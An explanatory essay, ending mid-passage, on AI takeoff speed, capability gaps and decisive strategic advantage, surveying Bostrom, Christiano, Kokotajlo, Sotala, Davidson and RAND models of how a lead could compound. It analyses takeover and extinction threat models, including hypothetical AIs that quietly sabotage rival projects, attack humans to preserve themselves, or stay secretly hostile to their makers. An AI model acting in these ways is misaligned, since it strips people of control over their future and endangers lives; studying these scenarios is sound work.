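# Takeoff speed, the capability gap, and whether an AI's lead could be used to eliminate humanity

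## What do takeoff speed, capability gap and decisive advantage mean?

In the study of AI risk, a *takeoff* is the transition from AI roughly as capable as humans to AI far more capable, and *takeoff speed* is how long that transition takes. Both terms are used in debating whether, once AI systems do the work of improving AI, one of them might get so far ahead, so quickly, that nobody could stop it from killing everyone or taking permanent control. The argument that this could happen depends on several separate claims, some about computer science and some about war, and people who accept one often reject another.

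### From an intelligence explosion to a takeoff

The British statistician I. J. Good published the original idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and wrote that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations). He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

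His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he was not raising an alarm. In his best-known sentence, he calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations drop this condition, though Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it, and a great deal of later writing on AI risk is about it.

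Good did not say how long the explosion would last, settle whether one machine or thousands would go through it, or explain what a machine in the lead could do to the people behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up these questions in *Superintelligence* (2014), which established most of the vocabulary. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a summary for an online reading group on the book, lists the milestones on Bostrom's growth curve. A machine first reaches human level. It then reaches the *crossover*, after which most of its further improvement comes from its own work rather than its makers'. Later it matches the whole of human civilisation, and after that it reaches what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence.

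Grace uses Google to explain the crossover. Suppose Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster. Its own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so the company saves about 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback loop exists but has almost no effect. A company reaches the crossover only when its product does most of the work that goes into the product. AI might do this, since AI research is cognitive work. *Automated AI research* means that AI systems do all the work of improving AI, so human researchers no longer affect the pace. If progress then accelerates through better algorithms and data, without more chips, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*.

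Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they take. A slow takeoff takes decades or longer, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. The duration determines who can respond. Over decades, people can pass laws, found institutions and correct their mistakes. Over months, a government can act with the means it already has. If a takeoff took only a few hours, hardly anyone outside the laboratory would know that something had happened.

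Bostrom, who models the pace of takeoff as effort divided by difficulty, considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely but could not exclude a slow one. Grace rebuilt his reasoning as a ten-step derivation and did not think it held. She thought the weakest step was the assumption that, before the crossover, a lot of effort on a fairly tractable problem either produces explosive growth by itself or means the crossover is close.

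### Slow by one clock, fast by another

AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical precedents for AI progress, points out that Bostrom's scale is hard to apply because nobody can say exactly when a takeoff starts or ends. *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), uses a clearer test. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

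Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest expansion of the world economy in recorded history. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now. A slow takeoff would still fit the historical pattern in one respect. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled without first having doubled over an interval four times as long, and found them only before 3,000 BC. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build. Someone should therefore build the worse version first, and it should already transform the economy and military power nearly as much.

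The test looks at the economy, though, and the economy can move differently from the machines. A short calculation in the discussion around *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, brings this out. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is simply human output plus AI output. Hold human output constant at 1, let AI output be *a*, and let *a* multiply by *g* every year. World output first doubles within a year when

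1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when *a* is 1, meaning that machines produce as much as all humans together. Over the preceding four years, world output has grown from about 1 to 2. A little growth in human output makes this a complete four-year doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when machines produce only a third as much as humans do. World output is then 1.33, so no four-year doubling has occurred and the takeoff counts as fast.

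Yet even at fivefold growth a year, AI output would take more than four years to grow from a thousandth of human output to match it. Engineers would see steady progress over that time. If capability rose in step with output, the takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition but fast by Christiano's test. A commenter on the post raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, as measured by output, from 30% to 40–50%.

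The two definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose middling AI systems double the world economy in four years, and some years later one laboratory's system goes from human level to far beyond it in a week, leaving people a week to respond. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, because the economic doubling came first, but fast by Bostrom's, which is based on how long the jump from human level takes.

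A third definition starts takeoff earlier than the other two. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The report measures the distance between these two levels in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A forecaster could consistently expect takeoff to last ten years by this definition and six months by Bostrom's, because most of the ten years would pass before AI reached human level.

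Some of the disagreement about takeoff is only about words. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, concludes that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement among forecasters. But it also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions, and it lists the speed of capability gain among the real points of dispute. For questions of survival, Bostrom's measure of takeoff in calendar time is vague but more useful than output figures, because defenders need to know how many months they have and output figures may arrive too late to tell them.

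### Ahead of whom?

A takeoff matters for conflict only through the gap it opens between a system and its opponents. This *capability gap* is how far the system exceeds them at the tasks that decide a conflict. A *lead* is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. A three-month lead can mean a small capability gap or a very large one, depending on how much capabilities change in three months.

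A capability gap has to be measured against a specific opponent. Bostrom applies this to his list of "cognitive superpowers", the skills that would matter most to an AI seeking control: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to the reading group's summary *Superintelligence 8*, these powers are relative to the other agents nearby. A system that can break into any network today has a hacking superpower, but would lose it if everyone else's defences caught up, even if the system got no worse at hacking.

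Three different opponents turn up in the literature, often without a label.

The oldest comparison is between an AI and unaided humans, who have roughly the tools people have now. Good's paper describes this gap, and most people imagine it when they picture a superintelligence arriving in an otherwise ordinary world. Another comparison is between the AI and humans who can use other AIs to search for intruders, design vaccines or fight. A third is between one AI project and the next, such as two companies or the United States and China.

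These gaps can differ enormously at the same moment. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from a common objection to the classic picture of takeoff, which is that it's very unrealistic for one project's AI to go through an intelligence explosion alone. If many projects go through the explosion together, the best system may be as far above unaided humans as anyone feared, but only a few weeks ahead of its nearest competitor. Its lead over humans equipped with other AIs then depends on those AIs. If they work reliably for their owners, this lead is little larger than the gap between projects. If they don't, or if they side with the leading AI, humans must face it unaided.

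Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that under a fast takeoff the first project would be far more advanced than its rivals, while under a slow one several projects would advance together and none would get a massive lead. This is a reason to expect a slow takeoff to produce a smaller gap between projects, but not a smaller gap between the machines, taken together, and people.

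Strategic advantage also depends on who counts as one side. In a companion post, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program could together be worth far more than the rest of humanity's efforts and still hold no strategic advantage, because different owners control different copies. Capability becomes power over others only when it is used as a unit, which has never happened with most technologies.

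### What makes an advantage decisive

Bostrom calls a large enough gap a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. A project with this advantage could use it to form a *singleton*, his term for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Grace's summary distinguishes the two because a project may gain the advantage and then choose not to use it.

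At least once, a country has come close to holding a decisive strategic advantage and using it. Pimpale recounts that from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war on the Soviet Union before that changed. Eisenhower refused: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." It is far from obvious that the advantage was decisive, since the few bombs of the first years might not have beaten a country that had survived the German invasion. Even if they would have, the United States was unwilling to use them for a preventive war.

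Pimpale therefore defines an actor as having a decisive advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own development continues. Including willingness makes sense for democracies, which would never release a plague that kills 99% of humanity. For an AI, it is better to consider ability and willingness separately, because the evidence about ability, which concerns weapons, factories and defences, is very different from the evidence about willingness.

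Whichever definition is used, a decisive advantage has to beat the defences that exist at the time. The EA Forum's topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Among nuclear powers, Pimpale adds, the advantage must also overcome deterrence, which requires that the victim be unable or unwilling to strike back, or unable to do harm that the attacker cares about.

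Some writers use a looser threshold, *takeover-capable AI*, for AI so capable that human institutions could no longer prevent a takeover through any plausible action within a few months. An AI can meet this threshold before it has taken over.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms the classic argument for extinction can be set out in order, each step resting on the ones above it.

1. AI research speeds itself up. The tests of this claim are whether AI research that runs itself could open a gap within months, and how fast the gap is in fact opening in 2026.
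2. A gap opens before others respond. This depends on how a head start turns into a capability gap. It is also the step that a slow takeoff threatens most directly, which raises the question whether a slow takeoff would remove the danger.
3. The gap gives overwhelming power. Here one has to ask how large a lead over humanity would be enough, and whether intelligence can make up for slow experiments and missing factories.
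4. That power suffices to eliminate humans. The issue is whether an AI with a decisive lead could kill everyone and keep itself running afterwards.
5. The system chooses to use it. This turns on when an AI with a lead would find an attack worth the risk.

If a person gives each of the five steps a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of all five is about 33%. So a person can find every step plausible and still think the conclusion is unlikely.

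The first step is the easiest to monitor. Sarma and colleagues identify how much AI accelerates AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. The first three steps leave open who holds the power. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert opinion along these lines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect automated research to turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one, and expect the winning state or company to keep its AI under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace and extent of progress but expect the winner to lose control of its AI. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone the means to prevail over all others, which amounts to rejecting the third step. An argument that the United States could use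 superintelligence to disarm China, if it is sound, supports the third step but has no bearing on the fifth.

### Ruling and destroying are different bars

Between its third and fourth steps, the argument shifts from dominating the world to eliminating the people in it. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage covers only domination, and the researcher Kaj Sotala has criticised the original concept on this point. An AI could eliminate humanity without ever holding such an advantage if it destroyed civilisation and perished along with it, because it would never have dominated the world.

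In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) adds a lower threshold, the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. An AI could reach this threshold without being superintelligent if certain crucial capabilities, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, were good enough to overcome the defences of the day. A person with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could do damage on this scale without any superhuman ability, by starting a third world war.

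Domination requires more than this, and the EA Forum page suggests that it may require being safe from existing or future attacks. An engineered pandemic might kill most of humanity but leave the survivors in control of the power stations, the chip factories and the off switch, so for an AI that means to survive, killing a great many people is very different from killing everyone. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, observes that an AI gains little by destroying civilisation if it depends on electricity from human-operated plants and cannot build or run its own. To benefit from human extinction, it would need more than weapons. It would have to be a *self-sufficient AI*, able to keep itself and its physical infrastructure running and growing without human labour.

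An AI could also take control without eliminating humanity. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google makes its decisions on the advice of a strategy AI. The company grows too powerful for society to stop, code written by the AI quietly sabotages other people's AI projects, and Google becomes the dominant world power, with the AI in effective control. This scenario doesn't require anyone to die. If it is permanent, such an outcome is usually called *disempowerment*, the lasting loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. An AI that still needed human workers would have a practical reason to stop at disempowerment.

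An AI that cares less about human lives can use cruder methods, so it may need a smaller capability gap. In Sotala's example, an AI that cares only about calculating digits of pi might be willing to wipe out civilisation to remove a possible threat. An AI that aims at the happiness of people now alive would have to take over with few deaths, which may require more sophisticated abilities than a massacre.

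If an AI depends on human labour, self-preservation discourages it from attacking humans only while waiting is safe. Sotala allows that a system that believed humans were about to destroy it might attack without knowing whether it could rebuild, since it would prefer a poor chance of surviving alone to none.

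## How does a head start become a capability gap?

Two AI projects can stay six months apart for years while the capability gap between their systems grows from modest to enormous, because progress speeds up and each six months brings more of it.

### Lead times pace

Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level after a delay of *L* years. The gap between them is then whatever the leader has gained in the last *L* years. At a steady pace this is simply the lead multiplied by the rate of progress. Because AI progress comes in multiples (twice the compute, ten times the compute), the multiplication takes place in the exponent. Let effective compute grow tenfold in an ordinary year, and let *s* be the number of ordinary years of progress that fit into one calendar year. Then

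gap = 10^(*s* × *L*).

For a six-month lead, *L* is 0.5. At the ordinary pace, the leader has about 3 times (10^0.5) the follower's effective compute. If three years of progress fit into one, the same lead gives it about 32 times (10^1.5) as much compute as the follower. If ten years fit into one, it has 100,000 times (10^5) as much.

Tenfold annual growth in effective compute is a round figure, but a plausible one. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) puts recent software progress alone at a doubling of effective compute about every six months, or fourfold a year. Training compute would have to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year to bring the total to tenfold.

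A gap of 100,000 means that the follower, using its own algorithms, would need 100,000 times as much computing power to train an equally good system. It doesn't mean the leader's system is 100,000 times better at anything. How much the extra compute improves a system's abilities, and how much power those abilities confer, are separate questions.

The same arithmetic describes how a gap closes. If the leader advances for six months at the fastest of these paces and then hits a ceiling, a follower six months behind on the same path is 100,000 times behind on the day the leader stops. Three months later the follower is about 300 times behind, and three months after that it has caught up. A leader who means to use this kind of advantage has to do so before then.

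### A follower that stands still

Unaided humans will not reach the AI's present level after some delay, because their memory, speed of thought and number of experts change little in a decade. The delay that matters for them is their response time, which runs from the first sign of a dangerous system until people have acted effectively against it. If the response takes *T* years, the AI's effective compute grows by a factor of 10^(*s* × *T*) in the meantime.

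| Time people need to notice and act | AI's gain at the ordinary pace | Gain if 3 years of progress fit into one | Gain if 10 years fit into one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 7 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 6 times | 300 times |
| 6 months | 3 times | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

The capability gap depends on the pace of progress multiplied by the response time, so halving the response time protects people exactly as much as halving the pace. At the fastest pace in the table, a society that acts within one month of becoming alarmed by a system faces one about 7 times more advanced, while a society that needs six months faces one 100,000 times more advanced. Evidence gathered about the earlier system may then be of very little use for understanding the later system.

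This is also why the definition of takeover-capable AI includes a period of "a few months". The point of no return depends on how quickly people can respond as well as on what the AI can do. If institutions need a year rather than the few months the definition allows, they have to start earlier to be safe, when the AI is weaker and the case for acting is harder to make.

Close competition between AI projects doesn't help with this delay, unless people can use one project's AI to defend themselves against another's.

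### How long the leads are in 2026

Measured leads between developers run from a few months to a little over a year. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index, Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An October 2025 estimate put the lag at three months.

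The latest report suggests that China's lag may be growing again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that the lag could reach nine months, as Chinese laboratories face export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

At tenfold growth a year, a four-month lead amounts to a factor of about 2, a seven-month lead to about 4, and a nine-month lead to nearly 6. If ten years of progress happened in one year and the leads stayed the same length, the factors would be roughly 2,000, 700,000 and 30 million.

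These measurements are less precise than they look. Edwards and Emberson's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the index. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. The frontier may have risen faster than its trend in early 2026, or the mismatch may come from the method. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that developers release models in steps, so a follower's score rarely matches any earlier leader's score exactly. Comparing the follower with the leader's next model above or below it gives a lag that is too short or too long, so scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both sides' scores and compare those.

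Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Stanford and Epoch do disagree about whether a Chinese model ever drew level, but a 2.7% lead in score is compatible with a lag of several months. The percentage depends on where the scale begins, and it doesn't show how many months the follower needs to catch up, which is all that matters for the arithmetic above.

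Frontier developers also have many followers, which makes it more likely that one of them is close behind. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American companies at the frontier with a changing group of dozens in China. But all these figures concern models that outsiders can test, so a developer that keeps its best system private has a longer lead than anyone else can measure.

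### Why growth has to accelerate

Amadori and colleagues describe the dominance doctrine as relying on "exponentially compounding progress" once AI research is automated. They cite Leopold Aschenbrenner (*Situational Awareness*), who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

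Exponential growth alone does not widen the relative gap between a leader and a follower. If two economies both double every 30 years and one is eight times the size of the other, it will still be eight times the size a century later, although the absolute difference will have grown. The same is true of two AI projects that both gain a factor of ten every year.

The ratio widens only if the growth rate itself goes up as a system or an economy advances. Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, uses a simple equation for this kind of growth, in which whatever is larger also grows faster:

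*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

For example, a leader might start at 2 and a follower at 1, with the unit of time chosen so that *k* is 1. The leader is then twice the follower's size at time 0, 3 times its size at 0.25, 6 times at 0.4, and 51 times at 0.49. At 0.5 the leader's curve goes to infinity, which only means that the equation no longer describes anything real.

The follower still reaches every level exactly 0.5 units of time after the leader did. A fixed lead can therefore turn into an exploding capability gap, even if there is no sabotage or secrecy and the follower makes no mistakes.

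### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

The calculations so far assume that the leading project keeps its lead, measured in time, as progress accelerates. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that this could happen even in a soft takeoff, in which many projects advance together and the future looks like the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times.

He argued from military history that, since industrialisation began, a 30-year lead in technology has been enough to beat almost anyone. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage should shrink in proportion, to between three years and about four months, and technology projects sometimes have leads of that length.

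Kokotajlo described a toy model of how a project might keep such a lead. In the model, every project can use all public innovations plus the private ones it has hoarded. The project with the largest hoard innovates slightly faster than the second-best project, so it pulls further ahead, though it never invents as much as the rest of the world combined. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a soft takeoff would give a single project or AI the ability to gain a decisive advantage.

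Kokotajlo later withdrew the central step of his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he says that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance hardly grows, and the second car needs less and less time to cover it as both speed up. The wind stands for public knowledge. If a project makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from everyone else, its lead in ideas may grow a little, but its lead in time collapses.

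Suppose the leading project has hoarded three years' worth of ideas at the present pace, and public research then makes everyone ten times faster. The follower can now work through those ideas in about four months. By Kokotajlo's own reasoning, the lead needed for a decisive advantage has also fallen, from 30 years to three. The leader therefore has about a tenth of the lead it needs, just as it did before the acceleration.

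In the formula at the start of this section, the pace is now ten times faster and the lead ten times shorter, so the gap is unchanged. A six-month lead that is worth a factor of 3 today would shrink to a tenth of its length but still be worth a factor of 3, rather than 100,000.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. In the discussion below the review, he added that the corrected argument supports nearly the opposite of the original one, since a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely a takeoff is distributed. He still thought that a single company would probably gain such an advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

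With this correction, the source of the acceleration matters a great deal. Published papers, products on open sale and better chips for everyone speed up all projects, leaving the gap between them roughly unchanged. If a laboratory's own AI systems do its research and it keeps the results to itself, its lead holds and the capability gap grows explosively. This is why the prospect of automated research inside one company raises more alarm about decisive advantages than an equally fast general economic boom does.

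### Leaks, theft and sabotage

A leader that relies on hoarding also has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo thought this would be easier than it sounds, because spies and leakers would still have to recruit, persuade and win promotion at human pace, inside the same companies and governments. Speeding up research tenfold or a hundredfold would therefore not multiply leaks by as much. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but spies had decades to work, and an entire economy leaks far more than one project does.

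This argument is convincing for slow ways of spreading knowledge, such as hiring away an engineer or taking a product apart. It is weaker where the followers have capable AI, which can analyze and copy a product much faster than people can. The Manhattan Project is also a poor guide to the theft of a trained model. Soviet scientists had plans for the bomb but still had to find uranium and build production plants. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are a file, so a thief with enough chips can have a working copy the same day.

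Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider theft of model weights one of the main reasons no country should count on a decisive lead. They cite a five-level security scale, on which the highest level means a developer can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and quick fixes over a few months are unlikely to bring them to four or five. A competitor that can't steal the weights can still close part of the gap by distilling the model through its public interface.

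A theft erases the whole lead at once, but the stolen copy then falls behind as the leader keeps improving. If the leader makes ten years of progress per year, a thief who runs the copy without improving it is nearly 50 times behind after two months. To keep up, the thief must either have enough chips and skill to use the copy for AI research or steal repeatedly. Theft therefore helps most when the follower was already strong.

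Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether reaching a particular level of AI gives its owner power over everyone below it. They number the levels of capability and suggest that AI at level 30 might dominate opponents with AI at level 15, even though no single step between levels is decisive. This is plausible, but the lack of a decisive step protects followers only if the steps come slowly. If AI advances six levels a year, a 15-level lead takes two and a half years to build, which gives rivals ample time to steal, copy or catch up. At ten times that pace, it takes three months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that improvements in algorithms might produce leads of this size if each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

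States that fall behind could also take cruder measures, such as sabotaging the leader's data centres or hitting them with missiles. The prospect of lasting subjection would give them a strong reason to do so. It is uncertain how far any government would go, and whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage once both sides use AI for cybersecurity.

They argue that an intelligence explosion might not help the country that started it. To hold a decisive advantage, a country must stay in control of its AI, and very rapid progress makes losing control more likely. This is a good argument against racing, but it isn't a reason to worry less about extinction, because in the case they describe the advantage still exists and the AI has it. Stealing the model doesn't solve this problem either. If a model is secretly hostile to its makers, a stolen copy is likely to be just as hostile to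 the thief, so the theft would probably add a second hostile AI.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader could also turn its head start in AI into economic size. Davidson asks whether one country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output this way, without attacking anybody. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect such AI to speed up growth very much. If it does speed up growth a lot, and growth follows the accelerating curve above, the largest economy pulls further and further ahead of the others.

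Trade complicates this, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

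Countries also depend on each other. America could not make advanced chips without the Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Davidson replies that the loss from a break in trade would be temporary and would affect both sides. If every country's output fell to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. And if economies were doubling every year, or eventually every few weeks, that country would soon make up the loss.

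Davidson finds the spread of technology a much more serious obstacle. Other countries can copy what the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would also be eager to sell their technology abroad. An American AI company, for example, would earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build robots in existing German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led bloc is most likely to make that effort, by extending its present export controls on chips, but a small group that seized power and used obedient AIs to run the state could also do it.

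Davidson's appendix on a single company is closer to the case that matters for human survival, because a hostile AI would not have a country's conflicting interests. A company is better coordinated than a country and more likely to refuse trades that help its rivals. Suppose a company had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital could double every month, a nine-month monopoly would be long enough for it to reach $512 trillion and overtake the rest of the world.

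Davidson first thought this unlikely because he expected a doubling to take about a year, so the monopoly would have to last almost nine years. He later added that he had considered AI that was too weak, and that the relevant AI is whatever exists just after a software intelligence explosion. This makes fast doubling more plausible to him. The scenario also depends on governments not intervening.

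### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

Sytsma turns the disagreement between copying and compounding into a model of two economic blocs. A *decisive economic advantage* in this model is a lead that feeds itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance on any useful timescale. The core of the model is two gaps, both on a logarithmic scale: *x*, the gap in the quality of the blocs' AI, and *z*, the gap in how widely they use it. In simplified notation,

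yearly change in *x* = *ax* + *bz*

yearly change in *z* = *cx* + *dz*.

If *a* is negative, the follower copies and the quality gap shrinks. If *a* is positive, better AI builds better AI and the gap grows by itself, which Sytsma counts as an intelligence explosion. The term *b* is what a bloc learns from using AI, *c* is how much better AI encourages wider use, and *d*, which is always negative, is the follower's tendency to catch up in use. The gaps in quality and use grow whenever *bc* is larger than *ad*. This is always the case when *a* is positive, but it can also happen when *a* is negative. With *a* and *d* both at −0.2 and *b* and *c* both at 0.9, *bc* is 0.81 and *ad* is only 0.04, so the gaps grow even though the follower copies quickly. The full model adds hardware limits, which can slow the leader down, and income, which the leader can spend on removing those limits.

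Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values, giving the leader a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months. The blocs converged in about 20% of runs, however long the head start. The leader's income gap reached at least 100-fold within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responded. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and 96% of them included an intelligence explosion.

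These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen for *a*. Sytsma had no data for *a* in a world with automated research and drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, which ensured that most runs would diverge. The comparison between the two groups is more informative. Roughly four-fifths of the runs with a positive *a* reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others. In this model, a head start in AI rarely becomes overwhelming unless improvements in AI quality speed up further improvements.

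The model also leaves out much of what matters for extinction. It assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour and that its owners can rely on it, with no misuse or loss of control. Its intelligence explosions are slow. Even at the top of the range, the self-reinforcing term alone takes about 17 months to double the quality gap on its logarithmic scale, so the model is of little use for understanding a takeoff that lasts months.

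Even at this slow pace, followers who waited usually acted too late. Sytsma tested a policy of cutting the leader off from advanced chips and supplies once its income was five times the follower's. The strongest version of the policy prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases when improvements in AI quality were not self-reinforcing. When they were, the same policy worked in about 12% of cases, or about 25% if the follower acted earlier.

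## Could AI research that runs itself open the gap within months?

In most published models, AI research that runs itself could open the gap within months. If AI systems took over all the work of AI research, progress would probably run at several times its recent pace for about a year. The chance that it would then keep speeding up by itself is close to even. These forecasts depend on a few measurements and a larger number of guesses.

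### Bostrom's ratio and the argument about jumps

In Bostrom's own terms, his model of takeoff as effort divided by difficulty reads:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Bostrom expected optimisation power, the effort that people or machines put into improving an AI, to rise once the AI reached human level. At first this would be because success attracted investment, and later because the AI did more and more of the work itself. He also thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, might stay low or even fall. *Superintelligence 6* lists his reasons, including that a project might lack only one last insight, that a machine able to read could quickly absorb the whole internet, and that its owners could buy more hardware.

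The reasons based on reading speed and hardware now look weak. In the discussion under that summary, a commenter asked why a system that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and why its makers would not already be using a lot of hardware. That is roughly what happened, since developers trained language models on much of the internet, with enormous numbers of chips, well before the models matched human experts. That leaves the feedback loop. We can't use Bostrom's fraction to work out how strong the loop is, because the fraction is true by definition and nobody had measured its numerator or its denominator.

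The early debate therefore relied on analogies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", argued for an abrupt takeoff. He debated first the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, and later Christiano. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, economic growth and human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain enormously increased what its descendants could do. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for technological ability, so it is weak evidence about developers who aim at useful systems from the start, but neither man persuaded the other.

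The mathematical models that followed mostly describe progress as continuous, as Christiano does. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson stress that their argument requires only ordinary software improvements that feed back into the research, not sudden jumps. Continuous progress can still be fast, since their analysis allows for dramatically better AI within months.

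### When does the loop speed up?

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which then improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work. The balance between these two effects is measured by *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

The effect of *r* on the pace takes three steps to derive.

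If software doubles *r* times each time total effort doubles, then total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for software to double once. Because total effort grows by this same factor with every software doubling, the extra effort each doubling takes also grows by that factor. Each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before if *r* = 1.2, and 2.38 times as much if *r* = 0.8.

Meanwhile the last doubling of software has doubled the number of AI researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast.

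Dividing the work by the speed gives

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × time for the last one.

With *r* = 1.2, the factor is about 0.89, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. With *r* = 0.8, it is about 1.19, so each doubling takes longer. With *r* at exactly 1, growth is exponential.

This version assumes that twice as many AI researchers make progress twice as fast, which is generous. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden publish the pseudocode of their own simulation, and its exponent contains another factor:

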